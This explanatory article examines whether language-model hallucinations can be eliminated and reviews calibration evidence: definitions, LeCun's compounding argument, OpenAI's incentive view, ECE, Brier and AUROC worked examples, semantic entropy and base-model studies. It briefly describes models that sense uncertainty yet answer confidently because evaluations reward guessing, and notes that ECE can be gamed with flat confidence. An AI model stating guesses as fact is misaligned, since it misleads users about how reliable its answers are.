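# Whether language-model hallucinations can be eliminated, and what calibration evidence shows

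## What a hallucination is, and what eliminating it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and all of them sometimes produce fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a typical case. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a closed-end investment fund that it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had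 seen the letters. ChatGPT first said that the abbreviation can mean different things in different contexts, which is true of most abbreviations, but it did not indicate that its answer was a guess.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact instead of declining to answer or expressing doubt. This definition excludes gibberish and fiction that a user has asked for. It also excludes hedged errors, which is more contentious. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for excluding them because a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is only a hypothesis, which the user can check. For simple factual questions, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instead sets the probability of hallucination at one minus the probability of a true answer, so a hedged error counts in full. The choice matters because hedging cannot reduce the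 number of hallucinations if every error counts as one.

### Neighbouring failures

If a model answers a question about someone's birthday with "possibly 10 September, but I am guessing" and the date is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake. Giving the same wrong date without the hedge is a hallucination, whatever the cause, such as a false claim in the training text or a lack of relevant information. Yona and colleagues use "honest mistakes" for false answers in which the model's internal confidence is high. They still count these as hallucinations, and hedging cannot remove them because there is no internal uncertainty to express.

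Reasoning errors are different because the model already has the information it needs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The likely cause is that models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. They still count this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's prompt, whereas Yona and colleagues set reasoning errors aside.

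*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses a standard philosophical definition of lying: making a statement one believes to be false and intending the listener to accept it as true. A model that misdescribes a product because it was instructed to sell by any means may be lying in this sense. But when Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if the model knew it, three attempts produced three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The variation suggests that the model had no settled belief about the date and therefore was not lying.

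*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage the source did not support, even a true one. The paper illustrates the resulting confusion with a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

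Liu and colleagues usefully propose that anyone who uses the word should first specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see of it) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). An output is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false under that specification. But they also want to exclude what they call incentive errors, where a model may register its own uncertainty and still answer confidently because its training rewarded that. This exclusion fits poorly with their definition, which depends only on whether a claim is false, and it would rule out the cases that the dispute over elimination is about. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows a proposal by Augenstein and colleagues that instead separates hallucination from factuality altogether. Under that proposal,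 a hallucination is a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, and truth is left to a separate outside check.

The debate over whether hallucinations can be eliminated is mostly about facts that a model supplies from memory, so from here on "hallucination" means a confident error about such a fact. The term excludes lies, reasoning mistakes and statements that contradict a source document, except where a study counts these together with factual errors from memory.

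### How a model is built

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, across an enormous body of text. The result is a pre-trained or base model. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall distribution. Errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow because these follow regular patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none. A base model given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will tend to produce a date, even if the right one was never in its training text,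 because a date usually comes next.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample questions. Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Where a computer can check the output, as with programs and mathematical proofs, developers can reward correctness directly, without human raters.

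Post-training is also the stage where developers can most directly train a model to answer "I don't know", and what they reward strongly affects whether it does.

### Three senses of "eliminated"

A developer that claims to have eliminated hallucination might mean that its model never puts forward a false claim, even with a hedge. It might instead mean that the model still makes errors, but each one comes with a signal of doubt. Or it might mean that for any error limit above zero, such as one false answer in a thousand or one in a million, it can supply a model that stays below that limit.

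The promise about rates has to be about a method of building models, because a single model that stayed below every positive limit would have an error rate of exactly zero. The promise also means little without a stated mix of questions, since a model that does well on capital cities may do badly on obituaries. Under the definition above, having no hallucinations means never being wrong without warning. Never being wrong at all is a stricter demand, and answering every question correctly is stricter still. People often confuse the last two, but a model can avoid all falsehood by not answering.

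In the extreme case, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, but it is also useless. Kalai and his co-authors use this example in their 2025 paper to show why proofs about hallucination require care, since such a simple program disproves the claim that all language models produce errors.

They also describe a slightly better system, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it abstains on everything else. If its entries are correct and stay correct, it also passes in all three senses, and it is helpful within its narrow range. Anyone who objects that this is hardly a language model has a fair point about usefulness, but concedes that falsehood is avoidable. The remaining question is how much a model can answer while avoiding it.

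Suppose a model that has learned every fact in print is asked for the birthday of a private person whose date of birth has never been published. If the model names a day flatly, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365, and it fails on the first two senses. Whether its error rate stays below a chosen limit depends on how often such questions come up. If they make up one question in a thousand and the model gets everything else right, its overall error rate is just under 0.1 per cent, which meets a limit of one in a hundred but not one in ten thousand. If it names a day and says that this is a guess, it is still wrong nearly every time, but never without warning. If it declines to answer, it passes in every sense. The model has the same knowledge in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether it recognises that the question lies beyond what it has read, and in what it does then.

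The problem is harder for real models because much of their knowledge is partial. Yona and colleagues consider a batch of answers, each given with 60 per cent confidence, and suppose that this confidence is accurate. To avoid the 40 wrong answers in every hundred, the model must also withhold the 60 right ones. In a simulation they built to resemble published measurements, cutting the error rate from 25 per cent to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers available, so a standard of "never wrong without warning" appears to lose far fewer correct answers than "never wrong". But a model could meet that standard by attaching "I may be mistaken" to every sentence, which would not help the user tell which sentences to doubt.

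### Built in, or a product of incentives?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long held that the fault lies in the method. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture given at Harvard on 28 March of that year, put on a slide that models which generate text token by token "cannot be made factual". His argument is about compounding. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

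P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 per cent of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the argument at New York University on 10 September 2025. *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, in the trade publication PPC Land, quotes a version of the slide that adds the words "assuming independence of errors".

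The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which does not hold in general. On the letter-counting question, Kalai and his co-authors found that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, counts reliably, while DeepSeek-V3, which gave short replies, did not. The longer output was more accurate, the opposite of what the formula predicts for a fixed e. A model that always answers "I don't know" also produces its tokens one at a time, yet its e is zero. The formula describes what would follow if every token carried some irreducible risk of a fatal error, but it gives no reason to think that every token does.

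LeCun has since given a reason that does not depend on the formula. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he points out that experts can write training answers for common questions, but the possible questions are infinite, and on the long tail of unfamiliar ones "you get nonsense". This seems the better argument, though it leaves open whether a model could notice that a question is unfamiliar and decline to answer it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that on 1 April he still treated language models as essentially a dead end. By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that had raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative.

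*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a more sweeping version of the built-in view. It holds that language models have no internal monitor of uncertainty, and that when one writes "I'm not sure", the phrase is a linguistic construction that reflects no confidence signal. Measurements of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, bear directly on this empirical claim.

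OpenAI takes the opposite position. Its page of 5 September 2025 lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and answers that they are not, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The page also concedes that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because models cannot find answers to some real questions, and that OpenAI's own models still hallucinate. On this view, models guess when uncertain because the tests that developers compete on give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". The *Nature* paper with the PGGB example, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, likewise calls hallucination an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives rather than an inherent deficiency. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by another of its authors, went furthest, saying that post-training should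 reduce hallucination and that in principle nothing prevents it from going "all the way down to zero".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. LeCun's formula concerns a model that keeps answering at length, while OpenAI's reply concerns one that can stop. Both could be right, because no model will answer everything correctly, but a model might still never mislead anyone about how reliable its answers are. There are also proofs that errors are unavoidable, some for base models only and some for every computable model. For these too, it matters which sense of elimination they rule out.

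Yona and colleagues challenge OpenAI more sharply. They accept that a model can abstain, but doubt that it can judge well enough when to do so. OpenAI's own example illustrates this difficulty: a small model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain when asked a question in Māori, but a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

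## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is measured

The standard test of a model's confidence in its answers comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain tomorrow. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent forecast, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. The test only compares forecasts with what happened, so nobody has to know the "true" chance of rain on a particular day.

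The same test works for answers to questions. A model has answer calibration if, among the answers it gives with confidence q, a share q is correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on every question in a set, half about capital cities and half about obituaries, and gets 95 per cent of the capitals right but only 45 per cent of the obituaries. It gets 70 per cent right overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but badly calibrated on each half. Dawid allowed for this by also testing forecasts on chosen subsets, such as the days that follow a rainy day, because a forecaster can pass the overall test and still fail on a subset.

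Dawid's main theorem shows that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain of turning out well calibrated, however bad the record so far. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, so their calibration has to be checked by comparing their forecasts with outcomes rather than by relying on their own assessment.

### Scoring ten answers

Here are ten hypothetical answers, each with a confidence and a mark of correct or wrong. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

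| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

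ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps are 0.15 (three of four correct at 0.9), 0.10 (two of four at 0.6) and 0.20 (one of two at 0.3). So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of the last column:

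Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 or 0. The squared errors add up to 2.46, so the score is 0.246. Lower is better for both measures, and a model that always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25.

ECE depends heavily on how the bins are drawn. If all ten answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.60, so ECE is 0.06 instead of 0.14, because overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom partly cancel. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used ten bins of equal width, so their ECE figures are not strictly comparable. Small samples also push ECE upwards. With only four answers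 in the top bin here, accuracy can be 75 or 100 per cent but never 90, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap there.

A reliability diagram shows calibration in each confidence bin, whereas ECE combines the bins into a single number. The diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, with one point per bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the points at 0.9 and 0.6 fall below the line and the point at 0.3 sits above it. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A point based on few answers is weak evidence of miscalibration, and the one at 0.3 is based on only two.

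*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can also get a good ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the model had said 60 per cent for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero. The Brier score is harder to game. If an answer has probability π of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is π(1 − q)² + (1 − π)q², which is lowest when q = π. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy for every answer, which also makes the score usable as a training reward. The model that always says 60 per cent gets 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 per cent.

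All these measures need only the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was correct, and most benchmarks already supply both. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration does not measure how often a model's answers are right. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE and a Brier score of zero. It never misleads anyone and, by the definition used here, never hallucinates. A model that is always right but always reports 0 per cent confidence is as badly calibrated as possible, with an ECE and a Brier score of 1.

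Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten answers in the table form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of these pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.625.

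Three imaginary models show how far the two properties can come apart. Each answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Sharp | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Timid | 20% | 10% | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1 |

The flat and sharp models are both perfectly calibrated, with the same accuracy and average confidence. But only the sharp model's confidence scores let a user identify which four answers to discard. Dawid's version of the flat model is a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as each day's forecast.

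The timid model scores very badly on ECE but is easy to repair. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that if it rains on only 20 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, the listener should read "30" as "20". Similarly, one can read the timid model's "20 per cent" as certainty and its "10 per cent" as a sign that the answer is wrong. Relabelling cannot help the flat model, because it gives every answer the same label. For deciding when to abstain, AUROC therefore seems more useful than calibration, since a developer can often correct the numbers afterwards but cannot add a missing ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two for deployment. The doubt that Yona and colleagues raised, about whether models can recognise well enough when to abstain, is mainly about discrimination.

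Relabelling assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to calculate the correction. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, its predictions ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but the Brier score was a poor 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training cut the Brier score to 0.042 but raised the AUROC only to 0.987. With trivia-only training, the model also ranked story-completion questions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.606.

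### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A forecaster announces a number, whereas a language model produces text, and researchers have to extract a number from it somehow.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability of the answer token. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, listed the options by letter, ended the prompt with "Answer:" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next token. This works because each option is a single symbol. Without the list, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability between them, although they are the same answer. A long answer's probability would also tend towards zero however sure the model was, because it is the product of many token probabilities. Letter probabilities measure only the model's confidence in each option relative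 to the others listed. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration and accuracy both fell, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a model's probability of producing an answer should not be treated as its confidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and someone asks a model to predict the next toss. "Heads" is always the best prediction, so a model trained to be right should produce it with probability 1, even though it will be right only 70 per cent of the time. On this view, it is a category error to call such probabilities overconfident, as many studies do, because the models were not trained to make the probability of producing an answer match its chance of being correct. This may well explain part of the gap between the two in models trained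 to give the best answer. But the gap can still harm anyone who uses the probability as a warning, and whether the two match is still a fair empirical question.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which measures a model's confidence in a given answer. They first sample an answer from the model, then show the model the question and that answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability of "(A)" as the confidence. In another version, the model also sees several other answers it gave. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model sees five "brainstormed ideas", two of them Thomas Jefferson, before it is asked whether James Monroe is correct. Showing the other answers clearly improved the judgments on short answers and helped less on long ones.

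A weakness of P(True) is that the same model writes the answer and grades it, so the same error can affect both steps. Models also tend to rate their own samples as plausible, and without worked examples in the prompt, most P(True) values are too close to 50 per cent to be informative. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. P(True) was on average about 16 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn, where the answer appeared to be the model's own.

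The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage or a phrase. This works with any model, including those whose developers do not publish token probabilities, and users can see the result. Wagner and Abend consider it the sound method in principle, because a model rewarded for accuracy can then report 70 per cent for the coin and be accurate. They concede that current models often do it poorly. A stated figure does not separate whether the model has a usable signal of doubt from whether it puts that signal into words correctly, and the figure changes with the wording of the request. Phrases must also be converted to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven of them evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1, so a model that answers "very high" and is right 95 per cent of the time counts as overconfident.

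Whether a model appears well calibrated can depend on how researchers read its confidence, so a claim that it is well calibrated means little without knowing the method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, in its normal chat format, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. ECE was 0.11 from both the answer letters and P(True), but 0.41 from stated percentages and 0.45 from phrases. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. For every reading except the answer letters, they asked about each of the four options separately, and a model that gives all four high confidence is overconfident about the three wrong ones.

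### Agreement among repeated samples

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, did not agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The measure targets "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed used for sampling.

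They start by sampling ten answers to a question. Next they group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judges the entailment. Finally they estimate the probability P(c) of each group c and compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over groups instead of over strings of words:

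SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The full version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. When token probabilities are not available, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group and performs about as well.

One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gives the correct answer, the G12C mutation of the protein KRAS, and sometimes the G12D mutation. Suppose seven of ten samples mean G12C, three mean G12D, and no two have the same wording. Treating every wording as a different answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Grouping the samples by meaning gives a semantic entropy of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. If all ten had meant G12C, the semantic entropy would be zero, even if every wording differed.

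Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, all of them open models from 2023, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 for spotting wrong answers. P(True) reached 0.698, and entropy over wordings 0.691. These are measures of discrimination. An entropy of 0.61 is not a probability of anything, so it has no place on a reliability diagram. To test calibration, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, 70 per cent in the sotorasib case, and check whether the most common answer is right that often. (By this measure, they find base models remarkably well calibrated.)

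Two sets of samples can have the same confidence but different entropy. If five of the ten samples agree on one answer and the other five agree on a different one, the confidence is 50 per cent and the entropy is 0.69. If the other five all differ from one another, the confidence is still 50 per cent but the entropy rises to 1.50. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reserve "confidence" for the probability that a specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the spread over all possible answers. Confidence is the natural measure for deciding whether to accept an answer, and they suggest using uncertainty to decide whether to abstain or look something up.

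Grouping by meaning fails in some ordinary cases. When asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the other way round, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the grouping can depend on the order of the samples, and that a few mistaken judgments of equivalence matter a lot when there are few samples. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name a city in France, will also produce disagreement even when every answer is correct.

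A more serious gap is that comparing samples cannot reveal an error the model repeats every time. If all ten samples state the same popular misconception, the semantic entropy is zero and the agreement is 100 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover this case. The other measures are not dependable here either, because a falsehood repeated often in the training text can raise the probability of the answer token, P(True) and the stated percentage together. Only an outside check of the answers exposes such errors. They then appear on a reliability diagram as a point below the diagonal, which shows that some of the confident answers are wrong but not which ones.

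### Matching the text instead of the truth

Answer calibration compares a model's confidence with the correctness of its answers. The theorems that connect calibration with hallucination in base models instead use distribution calibration, which compares how often a model produces certain content with how often that content occurs in text like its training data.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the definition. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates a piece of information y, and p(y) the probability that y appears in a text drawn from the same source as the training data. The model is calibrated if, for every value z,

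average of p(y) over all y with g(y) = z equals z

Suppose four claims make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a body of text. A model that generates them 35, 35, 15 and 15 per cent of the time is calibrated, because the first two claims average 35 per cent in the text and the last two average 15. A model that generates each claim 25 per cent of the time is also calibrated, even though its probabilities don't distinguish common claims from rare ones. The definition concerns pieces of information rather than single words because a model can be well calibrated word by word and still write mostly gibberish, as was the case with old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it.

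Neither kind of calibration implies the other. Suppose the training text gives only one date for a person's birthday, the true one, and a model that has not learned it names each of the 365 dates equally often. The model has distribution calibration, because it gives every date a probability of 1 in 365, and the average probability of those dates in the text is also 1 in 365. Yet it lacks answer calibration, because it states each date without any sign of doubt and is almost always wrong. Its internal probability of 1 in 365 would be an exactly calibrated confidence, but its answer does not convey that probability to the user. A model that replied "3 July, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right" would have answer calibration but not distribution calibration, because the training text contains nothing like that sentence.

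Text can also misrepresent the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model that reproduced such text faithfully would have distribution calibration but be wrong about the usual colour of bananas. Conversely, a model can state the right probability without generating outcomes at that rate. Hu and colleagues report that models told that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time can repeat the figure correctly, but their probabilities of producing "heads" and "tails" do not match it.

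Distribution calibration is hard to measure in practice, because any fact has a vast number of possible wordings. Kalai and colleagues therefore rely on a much weaker condition in their *Nature* paper. They fix a single probability threshold and let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Their measure of miscalibration is

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

where p̂(T) is the share of the model's own output that falls in T and p(T) is the share of training text that does. Anyone with samples of both can estimate it. For a weather forecaster, the equivalent would be to take only the days with a forecast above, say, 40 per cent and check that the average forecast on those days matched the frequency of rain. Dawid's test demands a match at every level of confidence. The condition δ = 0 asks so little that a model can satisfy it by choosing uniformly among all plausible texts,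 without any knowledge of the language.

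## How well calibrated pre-trained models are

Next-token training rewards a base model for matching text, which does not obviously make the model's confidence in an answer match its chance of being right. The first broad evidence that it often does came from Anthropic in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, the probabilities the largest model gave to answer letters were close to the share of those answers that were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. Large models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for them. Across BIG Bench, accuracy on a task had no noticeable correlation with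 calibration on it.

The models had more difficulty judging their own free-form answers. Kadavath and colleagues had them answer trivia questions, complete stories, do arithmetic, solve word problems and write short programs, then measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. With twenty worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. The examples mainly corrected probabilities that were too high or too low. They did less to help the models rank right answers above wrong ones, which suggests that the models could already do much of this without examples. Accuracy was substantially higher when only answers with a P(True) above 50 per cent were kept, and the gain grew with model size.

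### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They fine-tuned the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label. The resulting model is no longer purely pre-trained, so the experiment shows what a little training can extract from a base model, not what the base model reports without it.

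On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated, but it carried over much less well to other kinds of task. The table gives AUROC (higher is better), then the Brier score (lower is better). The broader training covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic and Python functions, so the word problems were new to the model in both columns.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
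|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model did worst on story completion, where it gave low predictions for nearly every item. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50 per cent. On the word problems, broader training improved calibration, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

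A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pre-trained on different text, and compared them on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each predictor had learned a little about its own model in particular. The predictors also responded to evidence in the prompt, though they weren't trained to do so. On a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) rose from 18 to 78 per cent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

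### Fifty answers to each question

In the fullest recent test, from November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models), GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths). The test requires neither lettered answer options nor extra training. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Depending on the run, the model had to respond with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

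The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, reduced each answer to its core, such as a name or a number, and grouped the answers by meaning. The largest group's share of the answers again served as the model's confidence. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. There were more than 650 evaluations, including those of post-trained versions.

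Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both maths and trivia. It made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Size also made little difference, since models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated too, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error.

That last result differs from the 2022 result, in which larger models did better, but the two tests measured different things. The difference may be because a multiple-choice test requires a model to match letters to options, which small models may do badly, whereas sampling lets each model answer in its own way. A small model that gets very few SimpleQA questions right can only be well calibrated if its 50 answers to a question vary so much that the most common one makes up a small share of them.

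These results describe the most common answer among 50 samples, and a single sampled answer is less reliable. For example, if the most common answer makes up 70 per cent of the samples for each question and is right on 70 per cent of the questions, a random sample will match a correct most common answer 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). On the other 30 per cent of questions, the most common answer is wrong, so at most 30 per cent of samples can be right, which adds at most 9 percentage points (0.3 × 0.3). A single answer is therefore right between 49 and 58 per cent of the time.

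### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by considering a miscalibrated base model. Suppose it is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A simple adjustment would lower this loss by making every wording of the model's most probable answer somewhat less likely whenever the model is 70 per cent confident.

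The saving can be worked out. Let c be the model's confidence and a the share of questions on which its favourite answer is right. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by e^τ, then rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

ΔL(τ) = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this curve is c − a. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no value of τ lowers the loss. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in τ in the right direction lowers the loss. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best multiplier is about 0.64, which lowers confidence to 60 per cent and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

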